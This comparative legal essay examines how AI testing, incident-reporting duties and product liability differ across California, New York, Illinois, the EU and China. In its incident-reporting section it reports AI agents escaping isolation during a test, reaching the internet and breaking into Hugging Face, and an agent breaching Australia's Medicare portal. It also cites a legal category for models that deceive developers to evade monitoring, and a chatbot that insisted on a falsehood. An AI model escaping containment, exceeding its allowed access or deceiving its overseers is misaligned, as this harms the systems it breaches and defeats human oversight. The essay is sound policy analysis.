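Environmental assessments in all three systems follow a similar basic method of predicting effects, comparing alternatives and recording the findings. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are spreading in the same way, but faster. American and British officials tried to break the safeguards of the same model before its release. A network of government AI institutes, whose members include the EU and the United States but not China, has run joint tests since 2024. In 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for testing models on cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers and deception, with "red lines" that no model should cross. Most of its tests would be familiar to engineers at Californian laboratories. The laboratory ran them on both Chinese and American models.

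No Chinese rule requires a model that crosses one of Shanghai's red lines to wait for approval. The same bad result could bring an order from the European Commission, a lawsuit over a broken promise in California, a letter from the US Commerce Department, or an unexplained delay in Beijing. The consequences depend on who already had the power to stop a company, and a test protocol doesn't change that. Kahn-Freund would have expected this, though Watson could fairly cite the protocol as another rule that crossed borders with little trouble.

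The thresholds that define a bad result have so far moved between legal systems less than the testing methods have. China publishes its pass marks, though mainly for content. Developers in Europe and California largely set their own. The American government's threshold for cyberattacks comes from a classified benchmark, so a foreign regulator would not know what to copy.

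## Incident reporting: one incident under three legal systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well a group of its AI agents could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers (Narayan 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*).

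*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the breach, while California officials said it fell below their state's threshold for a compulsory report. A reporting duty is harder to copy than its form and deadline suggest, because the same event can be reportable in one place and not in another, and a company that does report may have good reasons to say as little as possible.

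### The duties on paper

The American columns below are based on California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and a 2026 Illinois law. The Chinese column is based on the China Law Library's English translation of the 2025 measures (*National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*) and a guide to them by the law firm Zhong Lun (*China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*).

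| | California | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights rules | Harm to networks or data above set thresholds |
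| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk | Owners and managers of networks, and companies that provide services through them |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Usually the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration |
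| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
| Confidentiality | Closed to public records requests | Closed to public records requests | Closed to public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | No specific rule for companies' secrets |
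| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by other laws; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under the data protection law |

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It can be any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
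- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last can cover an event that did no harm.

California's 15 days run from the day the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Every frontier developer has to report, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

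The Code of Practice makes the AI Act's vague deadline specific. A company that has signed it must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

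The Chinese measures were not written for AI. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come Into Effect* (2025) explains that they standardise procedures and deadlines under existing cybersecurity and data laws rather than create new substantive duties. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements* (2025) points out that their definition of an incident includes hardware and software defects, so the measures cover accidents as well as attacks.

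The Chinese rules require far more information than the American laws. Within four hours, a typical company must describe what happened, the harm and its response. It has another 24 hours for anything it can't yet assess, including the likely causes and leads on the attacker. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, it must send a review covering the causes, who was responsible and the lessons. A Californian report needs only the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. New York's office may require more information after an incident, but it has to write the regulations first.

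### Hugging Face under Californian and European law

No death, injury or billion-dollar loss is known to have followed the Hugging Face breach, so the first three Californian categories don't fit. The fourth, which concerns deception, is closer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception probably wouldn't apply. The agents also escaped limits that OpenAI had set, but that doesn't necessarily mean they deceived OpenAI. The episode would also have to show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, a term California defines narrowly.

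A different official could have read the word "materially" more broadly. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have mattered only if their officials had read it that way. Neither state's law was in force yet.

California had one other way to learn about the research model. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The office must restrict access to these summaries to staff who need them. The summaries cover only what the developer chose to assess, and one that arrives three months later is no use in an emergency.

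In Europe, the breach fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly includes cyberattacks, and OpenAI has signed the Code. But OpenAI may not have had to notify anyone, because the AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and most of these agents ran on an unreleased model. The Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August. If the exemption applied, EU officials may have heard about the breach partly because OpenAI wanted good relations with a regulator that could soon fine it.

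State prosecutors in the United States started investigating without a compulsory report. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, suggesting that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 20 August. California's did the same on 30 September, although his state's AI law had required no report, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. This followed the American pattern of control after the event, and it worked only because the breach had become public.

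### What China would have required of its own developer

No Chinese case like this one is public, so what follows is an inference from the text of the measures. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou lost control of its agents during a test, and the agents broke into a model-hosting company in Beijing.

The victim's duty is fairly clear. It would have to report within four hours of detecting the breach if it had lost personal information on more than a million people, suffered direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000), or leaked official "important data" in a way that seriously threatened national security or social stability. Otherwise, the measures would not require it to report.

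The developer's duty is harder to work out. The definition of an incident includes harm from software failures and doesn't specify whose network must be harmed, but most of the reporting form is written for companies that are themselves the victims, so officials could decide either way. The developer would also have a separate duty to tell the police at once about a possible crime. Breaking into a computer system is a crime in China, so a cautious manager would probably report the break-in even though nobody at the company intended it.

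The measures would require even less of a Chinese developer if the victim were abroad, as Hugging Face would be. The incident has to harm the nation, society or the economy, which presumably means China's, and nothing obliges the developer to warn a foreign company. The generative AI rules wouldn't require a report either, because they cover illegal content and users who break the law, and an unreleased model under test involves neither.

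The developer would probably tell the Cyberspace Administration anyway, because it needs the agency's clearance for its next product. That incentive may be stronger than any written penalty, but it also gives the developer a reason to understate the event's severity.

### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia showed that these duties do little across borders. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

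Australia has required organisations to report serious data breaches since 2018. But the duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The developer is better placed to notice because it has the agent's logs, but none of the five sets of rules in the table requires the developer to tell a foreign government or victim.

The state laws also don't require officials to pass reports on. California and Illinois list the bodies that may receive them: the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could conceivably include a foreign government such as Australia's, though the drafters probably meant state and federal bodies. Narayan proposes that New York share reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.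 This would need no new legislation, but it would not get reports to foreign governments.

Singer and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders. In aviation, international rules have for decades required the country where an airliner crashes to notify the countries where it was registered, designed and built and where its operator is based. For AI, the notice would usually have to go in the opposite direction, from the developer's country to the country where the harm occurred.

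American developers have a private channel, which is mainly a way for companies to warn each other. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement, whose parties include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. It is unclear how the agreement works in practice.

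### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the developers themselves and the companies they had breached. The compulsory reporting systems contributed nothing visible. Its author, Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU:

1. Require reports of near misses as well as harm.
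2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by trying out "safe harbours", which protect those who report from some legal consequences.
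7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would have brought the Hugging Face breach under California's law without any argument over deception. They also match the broader working definition in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. The paper found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

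But near misses are numerous. Dempsey cites one estimate of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour at frontier developers. A Californian emergency office could not investigate them all, and a few serious cases might be overlooked among the trivial ones. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on other industries and favoured a mixture of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. A workable version might require developers to report the worst near misses promptly and let them send the rest in batches.

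The safe-harbour recommendation is the hardest to carry out because officials would have to give up some of their power to punish. Two older reporting systems show why giving up that power matters and how differently countries have handled it.

### Data breach notices on their way from California

In April 2002 a hacker got into a database with the payroll details of about 265,000 California state employees, including legislators. The state took weeks to tell them. That year the legislature passed the first general law requiring organisations to notify people whose personal data had been stolen, and it took effect in July 2003.

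The original law covered only unencrypted records that combined a name with something like a Social Security or bank account number. Companies had to notify the people affected, so that those people could watch their bank accounts, but did not have to tell a regulator. The deadline was "without unreasonable delay". Anyone harmed by a violation could sue.

The law spread after fraudsters obtained records from ChoicePoint, a data broker. In 2005 the company first wrote to about 35,000 people in California, the only state that required it to. Officials in other states asked why their residents had not been notified, and ChoicePoint ended up notifying roughly 145,000 people. Other states began copying California's law, and by 2018 all fifty had one. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data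 breaches by about 6% on average.

Europe adopted breach notification for telecoms companies in 2009 and for nearly everyone else in the GDPR, but changed the rule so that the regulator hears first. A company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and it must tell the people affected only if the risk to them is high. China's data protection law also requires companies to notify both, but a company that can prevent the harm need not tell the people affected unless the authorities require it to. The 2025 measures added the four-hour deadline for large breaches.

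| | California's law of 2002 | GDPR | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hear | The people affected | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high | The regulator, and usually the people affected |
| Deadline | No fixed period | 72 hours to the regulator | Immediately; 4 hours for most large breaches |
| Main pressure on the company | Publicity and lawsuits | Fines | Fines and the regulator's goodwill |

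The duty to warn consumers had become mainly a duty to report to officials. Teubner would expect this, since each system tied the duty to whoever already did most of its enforcement. Watson could reply that companies on three continents now keep similar breach logs and run similar drills.

Germany also added a protection that is not in the GDPR. The GDPR requires companies to report facts that may show they broke the law, and German lawyers saw a conflict with German doctrine on the right not to incriminate oneself. The German data protection statute therefore bars the authorities from using a notification against the person who had to make it, in criminal proceedings or proceedings for a fine, unless that person consents.

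MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* compares the new AI duties to state breach laws, but triggered by a model's behaviour instead of stolen data. The forms are similar, but SB 53, California's AI law, omits the feature that made the state's breach law effective, which was reporting to the people at risk. According to CalMatters (2025), the public can't obtain SB 53 reports through records requests, and even legislators may see them with trade secrets removed. In this respect SB 53 is closer to the European version than to California's original breach law.

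The legislature reasoned that a public report could endanger people or hamper the response, which is plausible when a report describes how a model attacked a computer system. The public will instead get a yearly summary with the names removed. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that it is unclear what consequences a report will have. If neither the public nor a regulator acts on the reports, companies will have little reason to put effort into them.

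### Why pilots report their mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA's analysts remove the names before anyone else sees a report. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The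 programme has received more than two million reports.

Other countries have copied it. China's version has operated since 2004 from a civil aviation university in Tianjin, which likewise has no power to punish anyone. The EU made much aviation reporting compulsory in a 2003 directive, which it replaced in 2014 with a regulation that set a 72-hour reporting deadline. Under the regulation, employers must not punish staff for honest mistakes they have reported. Member states must not start proceedings over an unintentional violation that they know about only from a report, but this promise applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law", so it gives the least protection against criminal prosecution, the punishment people fear most.

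### When prosecutors have to act

American prosecutors can decide not to bring a case. Italy's constitution obliges prosecutors to bring one, and German and Swiss law impose a similar duty with exceptions. An aviation authority in such a country can promise not to fine an air traffic controller, but it can't promise that a prosecutor won't prosecute.

In April 2013 a controller cleared a Ryanair flight to climb across the path of a Portuguese airliner over central Switzerland. The aircraft came too close, but both continued safely and nobody was hurt. In 2018 a Swiss court convicted the controller of negligently disrupting public transport and gave him a suspended fine, and the Federal Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2019. Skyguide, his employer, warned that such judgments would discourage the incident reporting that air safety depends on.

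The duty to prosecute explains only part of this, because Swiss law also makes it a crime to carelessly endanger public transport, even if nobody is injured. A prosecutor with the same duty under a narrower criminal code would have had no case.

Prosecutors can do similar damage even where they can choose not to charge. In December 1998 the crew of a Delta airliner taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility saw a jumbo jet being towed across the runway and stopped in time. Dutch prosecutors, who have discretion to drop cases, charged three controllers. An appeal court found them guilty in 2002 but imposed no penalty. Bert Ruitenberg, a Dutch controller who represented controllers internationally, wrote that their incident reports fell by about half after the prosecution began. He was an interested party, and the fall could partly reflect fewer incidents, though such a large and sudden drop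 would be hard to explain that way.

The distinction between common law and civil law is therefore a poor guide here too. It matters more whether a careless near miss is a crime and whether anyone can credibly promise not to prosecute it.

In AI incidents, the risk of prosecution depends on the harm. Hacking is generally a crime only if it is intentional, so a German prosecutor would struggle to bring that charge against an engineer whose agents escaped by accident. If the agents had shut down a hospital's systems and a patient had died, the prosecutor would have to consider negligent homicide. China has the same offence and also criminalises breaches of workplace safety rules that have serious consequences. After such a death, an engineer in either country would have good reason to consult a lawyer before reporting the cause of the incident.

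### Lawyers and the cause of the incident

In the United States, the threat comes more often from civil lawsuits. Claimants can use discovery to get evidence from a company, but attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators, hoping that privilege or a related protection will cover the findings.

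Legal privilege doesn't always keep a breach investigation confidential. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a huge data breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or to write no report at all. A company that avoids writing down why a breach happened can't easily explain the cause to a regulator or a competitor.

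European and Chinese companies gain less than American ones by routing an investigation through lawyers. In EU competition cases, the Commission can read advice from a company's own in-house lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2010. Chinese lawyers must keep their clients' secrets, but China has no general privilege that would let a company withhold documents from the state. European and Chinese companies also have less to fear from private claimants.

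The right not to incriminate oneself also varies. In the United States, it protects people but not companies. The EU gives companies a limited version of the right. Under a 1989 competition law judgment, the Commission can demand facts and documents from a company but cannot force it to admit that it broke the law. Chinese law bars investigators from forcing suspects to incriminate themselves, but it also requires suspects to answer investigators' questions truthfully.

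These differences matter for the most useful part of a report, the analysis of an incident's root cause. The Code of Practice calls for this analysis, which could come close to an admission that the developer's safety measures were inadequate. Under the Code's preamble, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Code is voluntary and no court has yet decided how much legal weight that statement has.

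### A promise binds only whoever makes it

Deadlines and forms have moved between these systems with little trouble. The 72-hour limit appears in the GDPR, in European aviation law, and now in the AI laws of New York and Illinois. In 2025 the OECD published a common framework of 29 items for describing AI incidents. A developer could fill in most of them once and send the result to regulators in California, the EU and China, although China's deadline is much shorter.

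Protection from punishment is far harder to share across jurisdictions. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours from legal liability for developers that take part in a reporting system. A safe harbour adopted by California could bind the state's own Attorney General, but not Alabama's, who sent OpenAI his own subpoena, or a prosecutor in Milan. Developers know that a document written for a friendly regulator can reach a hostile one, so they are likely to write it for the most hostile reader they can imagine.

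Congress could solve the problem within the United States, as it did for reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A 2022 statute bars courts from admitting a company's compulsory report of such an attack as evidence. The AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have no similar rule. They keep reports from the public but don't stop the state from using one in a lawsuit against the company that wrote it.

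China's measures offer the clearest reward for reporting of any rules in the table. A company that had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. But the agency that receives the report also decides whether the company has earned leniency, and its decision would be hard to challenge.

Also, none of the five systems sends reports to a body like NASA, which has no power to punish. The EU's AI Office and China's Cyberspace Administration both receive reports and help punish companies. Illinois sends each report directly to its Attorney General, who can sue, and New York's office must consider passing reports to that state's Attorney General. California comes closest because its emergency office can't impose fines, but the office may share reports with state agencies that enforce the law. Legislators could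 give the job of receiving reports to a technical body with no power to punish and forbid it to pass on names. Each government would still have to persuade its prosecutors to respect the arrangement.

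## Liability: strict liability, fault and notice rules on the move

Liability rules decide who pays for an accident. Of these rules, strict liability for defective products, which applies even when no one was careless, has the best-documented history of legal systems borrowing it from one another.

American judges developed strict product liability over about fifty years. In 1916 New York's highest court let a driver sue Buick over a collapsed wheel, although he had bought the car from a dealer. He still had to prove carelessness. California's Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 1963, in a case about a man hit in the forehead by a piece of wood from his home power tool. Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes influential summaries of case law, endorsed strict liability for defective products that are "unreasonably dangerous" to the user. Courts in most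 states adopted it.

Thalidomide gave European governments their own reason to act. Around 1960 the sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, whose families struggled to prove that the manufacturers had been careless. The European Community drew on the American rule in a 1985 directive, under which a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Manufacturers can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence.

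Japan enacted a similar statute in 1994. China's Product Quality Law of 1993 drew on both American and European law. Its test for a defect, "unreasonable danger", is close to the American phrase, while its defence for undiscoverable defects and its ten-year limit on claims match the European directive. The drafters also treated any product that breaks a mandatory safety standard as defective, a rule that suited a country with many official standards.

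Most later borrowers modelled their rules on the European text rather than American law. Watson's theory explains this well, because a directive of 22 articles is much easier to translate than thousands of court decisions. The Americans meanwhile moved away from their own rule. In 1998 the American Law Institute recommended that people suing over a product's design should normally have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which brings back much of the old argument about fault. This change matters for AI because a flaw in a trained model is more like a design defect than a manufacturing defect.

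### Similar texts, few lawsuits

Mathias Reimann, a comparative lawyer at the University of Michigan, surveyed the results in *Liability for Defective Products at the Beginning of the Twenty-First Century* (2003). He found that dozens of countries had much the same rule on paper, but product liability suits remained rare and small nearly everywhere outside the United States. In another article that year, he called the directive's success a "hollow victory".

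A study for the European Commission found 798 court cases under the 1985 product liability directive in the whole EU between 2000 and 2016, though it missed claims that the parties settled privately. American federal courts alone often receive tens of thousands of product liability suits in a year, although most belong to a few mass disputes, each over a single drug or device.

Reimann's explanation rests on how lawsuits are funded and conducted and how damages are set, and has little to do with the definition of a defect. An American lawyer will often take a case for a share of the winnings, commonly a third, and charge nothing if it fails. In most of Europe the loser pays part of the winner's legal costs, so bringing a weak or expensive case is financially risky. American claimants also have discovery, and juries set their damages, which can include large sums for pain and an extra amount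 to punish the company. European judges award far less for pain, and most European systems don't allow punitive damages in such cases.

Social insurance also reduces the need to sue. A German who loses a hand to a faulty saw gets treatment and sick pay whether or not anyone is to blame, while an American with poor insurance may have to sue to pay the hospital.

Two disputes over hot coffee show the difference in scale. In 1994 a New Mexico jury awarded about $2.9 million to Stella Liebeck, who had suffered third-degree burns from McDonald's coffee. The judge cut the award to $640,000, and the parties then settled. In 2002 an English judge rejected claims by 36 people with similar burns, under the British law implementing the directive, because customers expect coffee to be hot. American judges have dismissed hot coffee claims for much the same reason, so doctrine explains little of the contrast,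 but only an American company had to worry about a seven-figure verdict.

### Europe makes software a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs online. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects that come from its own updates or from a system's ability to keep learning after sale.

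The drafters tried to fix one weakness Reimann had described. In the Commission's study, about half the unsuccessful claims failed because the claimant could not prove the defect or its link to the harm. The new directive therefore lets a court order a company to disclose evidence once the claimant shows that the claim is plausible. The order must be no wider than necessary, and the court must protect trade secrets. This power is far narrower than American discovery, but it is new to many European courts.

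A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

A court must also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions. The presumption about safety requirements could help people injured by high-risk AI, but the EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so developers will have fewer requirements to break until then.

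Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. They cannot recover for a damaged reputation or a lost contract.

Chatbots raise a further difficulty because the directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper's health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed it suffered a painful reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the patient will argue that the software was defective, and the developer will argue that information caused the harm.

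Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill to do so in December 2025. Only Britain, Greece and Italy met the old directive's 1988 deadline, and France took until 1998. Delay hurts injured people because an individual cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. In a country that misses the deadline, judges can follow the directive only as far as the wording of existing national law allows.

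The Commission had planned a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that require proof of fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims for lost business, discrimination or damage to reputation therefore still depend largely on the national laws of the 27 member states.

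### American courts separate the app from its words

An American federal appeals court faced the same problem thirty years before the horseradish case. Two people had picked and eaten wild mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. In 1991 the court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product, partly because strict liability might deter people from writing and publishing.

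In the best-known AI ruling, the judge tried to work around this distinction. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with one of its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead insofar as they concerned defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

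Whether a claim is labelled product liability may matter less than it seems. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, notes that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. The state judge overseeing the California litigation had rejected the claimants' product liability theory in 2023 but let them continue with negligence. Modern American law on defective design already resembles negligence, so the claimants lost less than the term "strict liability" suggests.

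One bill in Congress would expand AI developers' liability, and another would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let injured people and state attorneys general sue over them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals rely on their systems, provided the developers publish enough technical information. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

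California came closer to a special liability rule for frontier models. The bill its governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, and would have let the Attorney General sue when such harm occurred. SB 53, the law that followed, penalises developers for breaking their duties to publish and report, but creates no claim for harm. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the state traded away liability provisions and that industry lobbying weakened the law.

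People can still sue under ordinary tort law, and SB 53 may help them. A jury could treat a developer's failure to follow its own published framework as evidence of carelessness. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars companies from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

### China's default is fault

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued the *Opinion on Lawfully Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which contains 24 articles of guidance. Zhao points out that it is a judicial policy document rather than legislation or a formal interpretation by the court. It tells judges how to apply existing law, and in practice they are likely to follow it closely.

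Article 3 makes fault the default. Strict liability, or a presumption of fault, applies only where another law provides for it. To decide fault, judges should weigh how autonomous and transparent the system was, how serious and widespread its risks were, what the developer did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. They should also consider how far the user could foresee and control the result. Most of these factors are familiar from American negligence cases.

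The reasons for choosing fault were openly economic. Shen Weixing, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the main dispute during drafting was whether the rules would hold back technology and industry. He said a fault rule would keep companies from constantly facing blame. Under the Opinion, open-source developers who give away code modules and openly explain their functions and security risks may also escape liability, according to *以人为本智能向善* (2026) in People's Court Daily, the court's own newspaper. The EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software has a similar effect.

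A Hangzhou court had already rejected strict liability for chatbots. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI app about applying to a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong. After he proved the mistake, it suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally binding promise for itself or for the company. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"*, the court also classified the app as a service rather than a product, because generative AI has no standardised, stable quality that anyone can inspect, and so applied fault liability.

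The Opinion has separate rules for AI products, most clearly for cars. If a vehicle defect contributes to a crash, the victim can claim against the manufacturer or seller under product liability law. If a defect in a driver-assistance system combines with a driver's mistake, the victim can sue the driver as well. National Business Daily's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026) reports that courts can order whoever holds the car's data to hand over complete records of the event. This could matter a great deal, because some systems have switched themselves off a second before a collision, and until now the driver has usually taken the blame.

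Victims of such crashes still have to prove a defect, and Chinese judges have disagreed about what counts as one. *Product Liability and Safety* (Dai, Li and Yuan, 2026) describes two rulings on automatic emergency braking. One court found an electric car unreasonably dangerous and therefore defective. Another, in Taizhou, found no defect in a system that failed to detect certain objects, because the manual had clearly warned about this. If judges applied the Taizhou court's reasoning to AI products generally, developers could avoid much of their liability by writing longer warnings.

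China has its own ways to make up for the scarcity of private lawsuits. Dai and colleagues report that prosecutors can bring product cases in the public interest. In one case about unsafe food, a Guangdong court ordered two defendants to pay money to the state treasury and apologise in a newspaper. Such cases do not depend on contingency fees or juries, but an official has to decide to sue.

### A copyright rule reaches chatbots

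The Chinese court used a much older rule for a chatbot's false statements. Article 7 of the Opinion covers text that a generative AI system produces by itself and that harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personal rights. The victim sends the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. If the provider does not promptly stop producing the harmful content, it becomes liable for the damage.

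The rule comes from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998. Websites feared that copyright owners would sue them for what their users uploaded. Congress gave them a "safe harbour", protection from damages, if they removed infringing material after a proper notice. A website loses the protection if it is "aware of facts or circumstances from which infringing activity is apparent" and does nothing. Congressional reports called such facts a "red flag". Users can send a counter-notice, and the website must then restore the material unless the copyright owner sues.

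The EU adopted the idea in 2000 but applied it to all kinds of illegal content. China copied the American version fairly closely in its 2006 copyright regulations, then extended it to all civil rights in a 2009 statute. The Civil Code kept the extended rule.

| | Which wrongs | Who wrote the content | If the company ignores a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998 | Copyright infringement | Users | It can lose its protection, and ordinary copyright law applies |
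| European Union, 2000 | Any illegal content | Users | It can lose its protection, and national law applies |
| China's Civil Code, 2021 | Infringement of any civil right | Users | It shares liability with the user for the additional harm |
| China's Opinion, 2026 | Harm to reputation, privacy and similar rights | The provider's own AI system | It is liable for the harm |

The table shows two large changes. In American law, ignoring a notice only exposes a website to a claim that the copyright owner must still prove. In Chinese law, ignoring a valid notice became a ground for liability. Lawyers in both countries talk about a safe harbour, but the Chinese rule also sets out when a victim can sue.

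The other change concerns authorship. The American rule was for companies that stored other people's files. In *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, Xiong Qi (2025) explains that Chinese courts have long applied the rules for storage services by analogy to new kinds of online business, and argues for doing the same with copyright claims against generative AI. The court's drafters reasoned similarly. One of them, Si Yanli, said that providers can neither foresee what users will type nor review every answer, according to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026).

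Comparing a developer to a website that hosts a libel is generous to the developer, because the website had no part in writing the libel, whereas the developer chose the training data, trained the model and decided how much checking to do before release. The developer can't read every answer in advance, but it can measure how often the model invents facts about people and try to reduce the rate.

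Deleting a false statement from a language model is also harder than removing a file from a website, because the statement has no single location inside the model and a slightly different question may bring it back. A developer can block certain prompts or filter the answers. Xiong suggests that if the same prompt reliably produces the same infringing output, the measures the law requires could include changing the model's parameters.

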